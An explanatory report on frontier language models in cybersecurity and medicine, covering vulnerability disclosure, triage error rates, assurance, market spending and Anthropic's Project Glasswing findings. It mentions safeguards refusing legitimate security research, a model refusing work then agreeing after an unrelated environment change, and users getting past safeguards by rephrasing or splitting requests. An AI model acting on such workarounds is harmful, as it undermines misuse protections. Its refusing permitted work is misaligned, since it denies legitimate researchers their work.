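# Frontier language models in cybersecurity and medicine: commercial use, risks and assurance

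## Basic terms: models, security flaws, triage and assurance

Large language models are AI programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, computer code or actions in response to what a user gives them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "frontier AI" in much the same way. Because these models are general-purpose, a company can sell the same model for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws, and for medical ones, such as answering questions about chest pain, with different products, access rules and tests for each field.

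### A model and the product around it

A model consists of an architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations, and parameters, the numbers that training sets. A system is the model plus other components, including at least an interface that takes in a question and returns an answer. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes these definitions for current AI. "Product" is the everyday word for a system that a company offers to users.

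A hospital might buy an assistant for its doctors. The supplier starts with a frontier model and writes standing instructions that the model receives before every question, such as to keep answers short, cite sources and suggest no doses for children. It connects tools, such as a search of the medical literature, and data, such as the patient's record. It also adds safeguards and decides whether a person must approve a draft before anyone acts on it. Changing any of these can change how the assistant behaves, even if the model stays the same. An AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, is a product in this sense. So is an agent, which lets the model use tools to carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one.

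Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a model. Companies train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They also screen questions and answers with filters, and use staff or software to monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. They use several safeguards at once because each one sometimes fails. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Verified access means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked, such as a security firm that needs help with work the ordinary product would refuse.

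The distinction between a model and the product built on it can determine who is responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court faulted what the developers had built around the model. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to build its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Those disclosures changed the product, but the personal data may have remained embedded in the model.

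### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Suppose thousands of programs contain a free software library for opening image files, and the library miscalculates the size of certain pictures, so that a specially made picture can overwrite part of a computer's memory. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps to coordinate repairs of such flaws. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out six phases for handling them: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

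A researcher discovers the miscalculation, perhaps with a model's help, and reports it privately to the library's maintainers. They triage the report, which in security means deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. This takes time and skill, because someone has to reproduce the fault and judge what an attacker could do with it. The maintainers then write a fix (a patch), test it, and ideally ask the researcher to confirm that it works. They publish an advisory together with a CVE record, which gives the flaw a standard public identifier. They have little control over the last phase, when every program that contains the library has to adopt the new version. The banks, hospitals and households that use those programs remain as exposed as before until they install the update.

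Attackers can step in at several points, for example by finding the flaw before any researcher does. The flaw is then a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. To benefit, the attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. In this case, the exploit is a picture built to take over the machine that opens it. Definitions of "zero-day" vary, so two counts of zero-days may not measure the same thing. The glossary entry *zero day attack* from NIST, the US standards institute, requires a previously unknown vulnerability. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* also lists a sense in which a flaw becomes public before a fix is available, whether or not the maintainers knew of it.

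The period between the private report and publication is known as the embargo. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four partner agencies warn that attackers may discover the flaw independently during this period, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. But publication also helps attackers. They can use the advisory to locate the flaw, and comparing the old code with the new can show them what was wrong. Digital Watch, in *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, summarises official guidance that frontier models may shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation, which leaves organisations less time to patch. Releasing a fix without announcing it doesn't solve the problem, because users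 are far less likely to install a fix they haven't been told about.

A dual-use capability can be used for both protection and harm. Finding security flaws is an example, because the same skill helps defenders repair a flaw and attackers exploit it. In *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warns the organisations it advises that attackers can use newly found vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale, and urges defenders to see where AI can help them.

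### From symptoms to action

In medicine, triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A 60-year-old man whose chest has felt tight since lunch might tell a chatbot that he has heartburn and ask what to take for it.

His question can itself lead to harm, because he has already chosen a diagnosis and leaves out that he is sweating, which seems unimportant to him. A doctor in the room would see the sweat, but unless the chatbot asks for more, it has only his words and perhaps some health data he has shared. It may then give wrong advice, or state something false as fact, which is called hallucination. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case requires, such as an antacid when he needs an ambulance. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the case requires. It can also do harm, for example when a man with ordinary heartburn spends a frightened night in an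 emergency department, leaving staff less time for other patients.

The quality of a model's advice and the patient's outcome should be measured separately. Even when the advice is good, the patient may not act on it correctly. He may read "seek care promptly" as "see the doctor tomorrow", lack transport, worry about the bill, or remember only the one reassuring sentence in a long answer. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes a wrong answer more dangerous, but the patient may still come to no harm if, for example, his daughter happens to phone and tells him to go to hospital.

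In a clinic, a nurse or doctor who reads a model's answer critically can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. Consumer health products commonly have no clinician to do this. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) caution that principles for judging tools in acute care transfer poorly to consumer products because the user makes the decision.

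### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Any tool that sorts cases can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm where nothing is wrong, and a false negative is a missed case. The chance that an alarm is correct depends on both the tool and the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the problem is present.

Suppose 1,000 people send messages about their symptoms and 50 of them (5%) have an emergency. A tool flags 90% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged (its specificity).

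| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 (false negatives) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, about one in three, although the tool scores 90% on both measures. If emergencies were ten times rarer, at 5 in 1,000, only about one alarm in 23 would be real. Overall accuracy does not show how many alarms are false. The tool gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right, or 90%. At the original 5% rate of emergencies, a tool that never raises an alarm gets 950 right but misses every emergency. McKinney and colleagues illustrate this problem with the same base rate.

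The same arithmetic applies to a tool that searches software for vulnerabilities. Serious flaws are rare in well-kept code, so even a good tool can overwhelm maintainers with false reports. A maintainer can often settle a doubtful report by running the exploit on a test machine, but the man with chest pain has no quick, harmless test at home, and a false negative may be fatal for him.

### Assurance and its evidence

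Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in a form that others can check. The term began in accountancy. In the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), it covers measuring how a system performs, evaluating the risks, and communicating the result to those who must rely on it. The stated use is essential because evidence that an assistant is safe for doctors who check its drafts does not show that it is safe for patients who use it alone. It also helps to know who did the checking, since developers can carry out assurance on their own systems, as the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* acknowledges.

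A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and evidence. For the symptom chatbot, one claim might be that it sends adults with signs of a heart attack to emergency care. Test results would be the evidence, and the argument would be the reasons for expecting those results to hold for real users.

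Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other fields, including healthcare, adopted them later. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI focus too much on release, when a developer reports that its tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe to fly, they say, because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the case. They want the safety case for an AI system to begin with development and stay in use until the system is retired, as a clinical safety case should.

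The evidence itself comes in four kinds, and people easily mistake one for another.

To measure what a model can do, testers set it tasks under controlled conditions. In security they may use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. In medicine they often use examination questions or vignettes, which are short written patient cases. Where no single answer is correct, they score the reply against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Companies also use capability tests to judge whether a model has reached one of their own risk thresholds. Scores can mislead because the test questions may have been in the model's training data, and because the model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness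 or risk in the real world.

**How a product behaves.** Testers use the product as the customer will, with its instructions, tools, data and filters in place. They might put a vignette through the actual health app, or check whether a filter still blocks a request after several rewordings. The results apply to the version tested, and an update to the model or its instructions can immediately make them out of date, so McKinney and colleagues suggest that evaluators specify a locked version of the model.

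An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with a model and without it, for example using an internet search instead. A medical trial can compare doctors with and without the model, or record whether patients understood the advice they received. A model that scores well when tested alone may add little if users leave out many of their symptoms, or if experts already know the information it provides.

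**After release**, companies, hospitals and public agencies can track incidents, complaints, patients' outcomes, attacks and the installation of patches. This is the most direct evidence of harm, but it is often hard to interpret. Many incidents go unreported, the company may hold the only usage records, and there is usually no comparison group to show what would have happened without the product. Hospitals can get part of this comparison from a silent deployment, in which the model works on live cases but nobody acts on its output.

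### Misuse and error

Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which someone intends harm, from malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. In security, the main worry is often malicious use of a competent model. In medicine, it is often that the model errs or the user misunderstands it. A model that finds security flaws more reliably is therefore more dangerous in an attacker's hands, while one that recognises heart attacks more reliably is, other things being equal, safer for patients.

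Error and misuse are risks in both fields. A security model can report flaws that do not exist or write a patch that introduces a new one, and an agent can damage the network it is supposed to defend. In medicine, a person can invent symptoms to obtain a controlled drug, or ask about doses in order to poison someone.

Remedies for misuse do not work well against wrong answers, and vice versa. Verified access can keep strangers with bad intentions from using a capable model, but it does not stop a doctor whose licence the company has checked from believing a wrong answer. A human reviewer can catch that answer, but attackers will not submit their exploits for review. A company cannot enforce either measure on a model whose parameters anyone can download, because users can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards.

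## How much of the business lies in security and medicine

Spending and usage figures suggest that security and medicine are not the main uses of AI companies' models, although the companies often announce products for security teams and doctors. Businesses spend far more on help with writing software than on medical products, and the most detailed market estimate has no separate line for security. Most of the figures come from AI companies or their investors, so the source of each one matters.

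### Where the money goes

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates each year what companies spend on generative AI. Its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for 2025 at $37 billion, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. The estimate combines a survey of about 500 decision-makers at US companies with the firm's own model of the market.

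| Spending in 2025 | $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models, for building one's own software | 12.5 | 34% |
| General-purpose assistants and agents | 8.4 | 23% |
| Products for particular job roles | 7.3 | 20% |
| – of which coding | 4.0 | 11% |
| Products for particular industries | 3.5 | 9% |
| – of which healthcare | 1.5 | 4% |
| Model training and other infrastructure | 5.5 | 15% |

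Healthcare accounts for 43% of spending on industry-specific products, more than the next four industries combined, but only about 4% of total spending. Coding tools account for nearly three times as much as healthcare. About $600 million of the healthcare spending went on AI scribes, and Tully and colleagues place most of the sector's spending in administrative work and closely related tasks. Products that advise on diagnosis or treatment must therefore account for well under 4% of the total.

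Security spending is probably spread across several of these rows. Finding and repairing vulnerabilities is work on code, so some of the spending may count as coding. Some may fall under tools for IT departments, a $700 million category that includes responding to incidents. The estimate leaves out AI features that suppliers add to software they already sell, such as an assistant in a security firm's monitoring product or a note-drafting feature in a patient records system. It also doesn't divide the $12.5 billion for model access by industry. The 4% covers only products made for healthcare, so hospitals' total spending on AI is larger by an unknown amount.

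Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes Menlo's survey as the work of an interested party. Menlo's report openly argues that AI is a boom and not a bubble, which is a reason to be careful with its total. Menlo also credits Anthropic with 54% of the coding market, so it has some interest in making that market look large. But Menlo would have had to miss more than half of all healthcare spending for the two markets to be equal.

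The estimate has aged quickly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus required before it could sell shares to the public, is dated 26 October 2026. It gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 13.5 times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An update a week later gave third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In three months, one company took in more than Menlo had estimated for all purchases of model access in 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic's revenue includes individual subscriptions. Even so, the market has grown so much that its proportions may have changed too.

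The prospectus does not show what those proportions now are. It groups Anthropic's products into a platform for developers, the coding agent Claude Code and the office agent Claude Cowork, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A bank's security team or a hospital's billing office could be a customer of any of the three. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (华尔街见闻, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the notes to the accounts divide revenue by how customers pay, with $13.1 billion from metered use and $3.2 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026.

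According to that article, business users who do not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of those who do use it spend about twenty times as much, or roughly $1,500. A doctor who types questions into a chat window probably belongs to the first group, so it would take many such doctors to match the spending of a few heavy programmers.

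Outside analysts agree that coding contributes most to Anthropic's growth. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth and says the product's revenue had passed a yearly rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026. By comparison, Menlo's figure for all healthcare products on the market in 2025 was $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* also ranks coding first, but names a security model, Mythos, as a more recent source of growth.

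### What people use the models for

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude. In a 2026 edition, Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of usage, although only 4% of US workers hold such jobs. The index uses the company's own data, sorted by its own software, and covers only customers who connect to Claude directly through Anthropic. Nearly half of the company's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a hospital group that buys Claude there would not appear in the index.

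Medicine appears in the index mainly as a personal concern. On weekends, people ask less about slide decks and business letters and more about medical problems, emotional support and investments. Requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m.

Such conversations also use little computing, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, while building an app uses more than three times the median. Work conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Metered customers pay by the token, so a question about a drug interaction earns the company very little, even though it may be worth a great deal to the person asking.

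This is one reason medicine looks so much bigger when measured by users than by money. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health and wellness. It published the number while launching a health product, and someone who asks once about vitamins counts as much as someone managing diabetes. Still, no hospital system reaches that many people, and even a small error rate could harm a large number of them.

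The usual source on doctors' use of AI is the American Medical Association's 2026 survey. Press reports give two figures from it for the share of physicians who use AI, 72% and 81%. Different definitions of use could explain the gap on their own, for instance if only one figure counts doctors who summarise research papers with AI but never apply it to a patient's case. AI is common in the profession by either figure, but the figures don't measure how often doctors use it, what they pay, or whether a frontier model is involved.

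### Why the companies court both fields

Coding pays much better than security or medicine, but AI companies pursue all three partly because they cannot count on coding alone. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that software developers were unusually eager customers and that cheaper software leads companies to build more of it. Other office work may not grow in the same way. For example, an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. Anthropic also needs new kinds of customers to meet its spending commitments. Lorica calculates that its agreements for computing power total nearly $800 billion over several years, while most of its customers have made no long-term promise to buy. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that metered use supplied 80% of first-half revenue and that one equipment lease commits the company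 to about $125 billion in rent over five years.

Medicine is an attractive market because its labour is expensive and much of its work is text. Tully and colleagues estimate that clinicians spend about one hour on documentation for every five hours of care, and that a good AI scribe cuts this by more than half. A hospital can compare the time saved directly with the price of the software. They add that staff shortages and thin margins have made health systems keen buyers despite slow purchasing and heavy regulation. Spending on AI products for healthcare rose from $450 million to $1.5 billion in a year.

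Security work also depends on scarce specialists who read large amounts of text, such as code, activity logs and vulnerability reports. Unlike in medicine, the suppliers' own models add to the threat and so increase demand. When a model can find flaws quickly, every organisation has a reason to look for its own flaws before attackers find them.

Security companies' sales talk since the spring of 2026 has relied heavily on Anthropic's Mythos model. In April Anthropic gave a restricted group of organisations an early version, and by The Next Web's count the model has found more than 10,000 zero-days. Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* collects what security executives then told investors. Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks said he had spent eight years trying to interest chief executives in security, and that they had become interested because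 of Mythos. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike mentioned the model eleven times in one call and credited it with raising the company's recurring revenue. Cisco's Chuck Robbins said customers were searching their networks for equipment too old to be patched, and he expected a long replacement cycle.

All of these people sell security products, and their remarks do not give a total for the industry. The finance chief of SentinelOne, another vendor, was more cautious, telling investors that budgets shift over several quarters and years. Financial analysts repeatedly asked whether the surge would last. Spending probably rose, given how many competing firms reported stronger demand, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Much of the money also goes to firewalls, monitoring services and new equipment. A company that replaces an old router because of Mythos spends more on security without paying to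 use a frontier model.

### Dedicated products and the choice of customers

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a product line for medicine and another for security. In medicine, OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to the public and ChatGPT for Clinicians to professionals. It has scored the clinician product's answers against criteria written by physicians. Anthropic sells Claude for Healthcare to hospitals and insurers. In security, Anthropic has Claude Security, which examines a customer's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, according to the investment research firm Sacra. It was still in public beta when Sacra wrote.

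More unusually, some security customers can buy a stronger version of a model than others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes the arrangements by mid-2026. OpenAI vetted security researchers and organisations and gave those it approved a less restricted variant of GPT-5.5 for finding bugs and studying malicious software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that passed risky questions on security and biology to an older model. It kept Mythos 5, from the same class of models, for selected users. An Anthropic manager acknowledged that Fable's safeguards would also turn away some legitimate security work.

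Axios finds that this arrangement lets two companies influence who succeeds in an industry they also sell to. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, and more than 200 companies and governments had obtained it. Security firms without access had to compete against rivals with a better tool. Claude Security adds to the problem, since Anthropic can now offer its own product to the customers of firms that depend on it for access to Mythos.

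The companies have a serious reason to be selective, because the ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. But the restriction also makes access scarce and valuable, and Axios notes that it lets the companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to release. Outsiders have little way to tell whether a company refused access for safety or for commercial advantage.

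How much this power matters depends on how far ahead the restricted models are. Axios left open whether organisations with access would build things that others could not match. Arora told investors that open models, which anyone can download, could already compete with Mythos. His company has an interest in that claim because it sells protection against attackers who use such models. If the claim is correct, being excluded harms a security firm less than Axios feared, and restricting Mythos does less to hinder attackers.

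These arrangements can change within months. Lorica found that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers therefore tend to move to a new model before a long study of the old one can finish. This makes it hard for a hospital to get evidence about the exact version it uses.

### Medical care and biomedical research

Companies often present medicine and biology as one market. In January 2026, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in the same post as new features for Claude for Life Sciences, its product for researchers. Healthcare customers and researchers do different work, and the risks differ too.

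In medical care, a model helps to decide or record something about a particular patient, such as whether chest pain needs an ambulance or what a doctor prescribed. A mistake can affect the patient within minutes. In biomedical research, a model might suggest which of a thousand compounds could block a protein involved in a disease. A wrong suggestion loses the laboratory time and money, but a promising compound normally goes through years of testing before doctors can prescribe it outside a trial. Success in research is weak evidence that a model will do well in care, because a model can be good at choosing compounds and still miss the signs of a heart attack in a badly worded message.

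Misuse is the greater worry in research. Knowledge of how a virus spreads between cells can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, so this part of biology is dual use, like the search for software flaws. Access rules also separate research from clinical care, where a family doctor with a question about blood pressure tablets does not need a model with looser biology safeguards. According to Sacra, Anthropic restricted a later version, Mythos 5.1, to trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it invited applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

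Security and medicine are therefore main areas of deployment only in the sense that companies build dedicated products for both and, in security, have also built a system of restricted access with few parallels elsewhere in their business. Neither is a main area by revenue or volume of work, because coding is far larger than medicine on every available measure of spending, and no published figure shows security coming close to coding.

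## Project Glasswing: finding software flaws faster than they can be fixed

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities in widely used software before attackers have models that find them as easily. It began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged nearly 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 629 of them as fixed.

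### Who could use the model

About 50 organisations had access at the start. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them, and reports that Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source bodies and up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more organisations in June, across more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

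In August, Anthropic also began offering the results of the successor model, Mythos 5, to customers who could not use the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, while someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Claude Security began running its scans on Mythos 5, and Anthropic started working with security firms to build the model into their products.

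Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the first partners, had already found that a model's own refusals were not enough. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview refused some legitimate research, then agreed to the same work after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers of access.

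### From suspected flaw to installed fix

The partners mostly searched their own code. Anthropic has published little about that work beyond saying that they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. It gives far more detail about its own separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

A scan needs a harness, software that divides the search into small tasks and runs many copies of the model at once. Cloudflare built one that typically runs about fifty agents in parallel, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. An agent that finds a possible flaw writes a small program to trigger it, runs the program and revises its theory if nothing happens. Another agent then tries to disprove the finding. Later stages merge duplicates and check whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw.

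Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate flaws in the open-source projects by 22 May. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by reproducing the problem and reassessing its severity. They found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overestimated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws.

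Maintainers have been harder to convince than the security firms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for the published flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

Two counts of repairs circulated after the May update, and both are correct. Maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities reported across 281 projects, or 6%. They had fixed 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, in some cases by Claude alone, or 14%. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, explains that Anthropic uses "disclosed" for flaws it has reported privately to maintainers, whether or not the public knows about them.

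Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people repairing them were already overloaded. The 90 days had run out for all of May's reports by late August, so later totals are a better test. The table compares the figures Anthropic (2026) published in May with those on its dashboard in November.

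| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| – of which without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled to 12%, but the backlog of flaws without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Each week over those five months, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws and learned of about 23 fixes. Some of the backlog will never need a fix, because maintainers will reject the report or consider the flaw harmless.

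Anthropic is a bottleneck as well as the maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, yet Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports from that process. Duplicates account for part of the gap, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has yet to report many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Anthropic adds the details of each finding only after its disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a fix, so the ledger lags behind the dashboard. This lag cannot explain the whole difference, because Garrity saw 421 fixes on the dashboard in early September, and most of their windows should have closed by November. Anthropic's published definitions do not explain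 the rest. Outsiders can check only about a third of the 629 fixes that Anthropic counts.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected early, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. The ledger addresses part of this complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the report, so that anyone can later check that the released report matches it. A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the report since publishing the hash, but it is not evidence that the flaw was serious.

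Anthropic publishes no figure for the last step, installing the fix. One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The flaw counts as fixed, even though some devices may still run the old version.

### What the checked sample can show

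If the 1,752 checked candidates were a random sample of the 6,202 that the model rated severe, about 5,600 of the 6,202 would be real. Just under 3,900 would be both real and severe, which is also Anthropic's projection. The sampling error on the 90.6% of checked candidates found to be real would be only about 1.4 percentage points in either direction.

Bias in which candidates were checked is a bigger concern than sampling error. Anthropic does not describe the sample as random, and reviewers may have started with the candidates that had the clearest evidence or looked most dangerous. If only half of the 4,450 unchecked candidates were real, the total would be about 3,800 instead of 5,600. Applying the rate to all 23,019 candidates would be even less reliable. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives 1,726 confirmed flaws at all severities,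 which leaves only about 140 among the almost 17,000 candidates that the model had rated medium or low.

The rate also uses a generous definition of "real", since it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). VulnCheck counts more than 1,650 duplicates in the ledger, nearly all marked since September, while the published rate rose to 94.2%.

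Reports to curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, show how much the definition of a correct report matters. In October, Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends enrolled projects the model's reports without human review. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers received on 5 November. They agreed that 41 (91%) pointed to a genuine problem, but accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Most of the others were ordinary bugs. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the batch provides little evidence about its errors on severe flaws.

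Neither percentage measures how many flaws the model missed. Reviewers checked only what the model had flagged, so another 10,000 undetected flaws would leave the 90.6% unchanged. To estimate misses, testers need code with flaws they already know about. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites one such test, CyberGym, on which models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But such a test can't include flaws that nobody has found yet.

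The first scan of the curl project's code may have missed a flaw that was reported later. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes that scan, which covered 178,000 lines in May and led to five findings, of which the maintainers confirmed one. An Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner later reported another flaw, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's machine under rare conditions. Stenberg calls it one of the worst in curl for a long time. If it was already in the code in May, the first scan missed it.

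### Mozilla and Cloudflare fix their own code

The best-documented success is Mozilla's. In April, the company released version 150 of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates the severity of 180 as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla also published some of the bug reports, including one for a 15-year-old flaw and another for a 20-year-old flaw. Across all its releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

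Mozilla gave 180 of the flaws a high rating, which it uses when ordinary browsing could trigger a flaw and the resulting crash looks dangerous. It generally doesn't build an exploit to find out more. One such flaw usually isn't enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off process, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one route out of the sandbox and failed, because engineers had blocked that route years earlier by changing the browser's design.

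Mozilla had tried older models on its code and found too many false positives to continue. Better models helped, as did a harness that required a working test for each finding. More than 100 people still contributed code to the repairs, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that defects are finite and that defenders can find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That is still a hope, because Mozilla's engineers expect to find more old flaws and every new feature can add others.

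Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and that Cloudflare's team considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Neither company gives the rate. Cloudflare is positive about the model but also describes its weaknesses. False positives were more common in programs written in C and C++, which allow memory errors that some newer languages prevent. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on.

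Cloudflare also doubts that speed alone will solve the problem. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. If it takes a day to test that the software still works, they can meet that target only by skipping the tests. Cloudflare recommends putting more effort into barriers that keep unfixed flaws from being useful to attackers, much like the one that stopped the model in Firefox.

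Both companies own the code, employ the engineers who repair it and decide when to release a new version. Customers of Claude Security are in a similar position. They fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic gives no severity ratings for those fixes, so they can't be compared directly with the 97 in open-source projects, but the contrast suggests that repairs depend more on staff and authority over the code than on the model.

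### The burden on open-source maintainers

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. Anthropic says a severe flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, 75 of 530 at the time, so it leaves out the slowest repairs.

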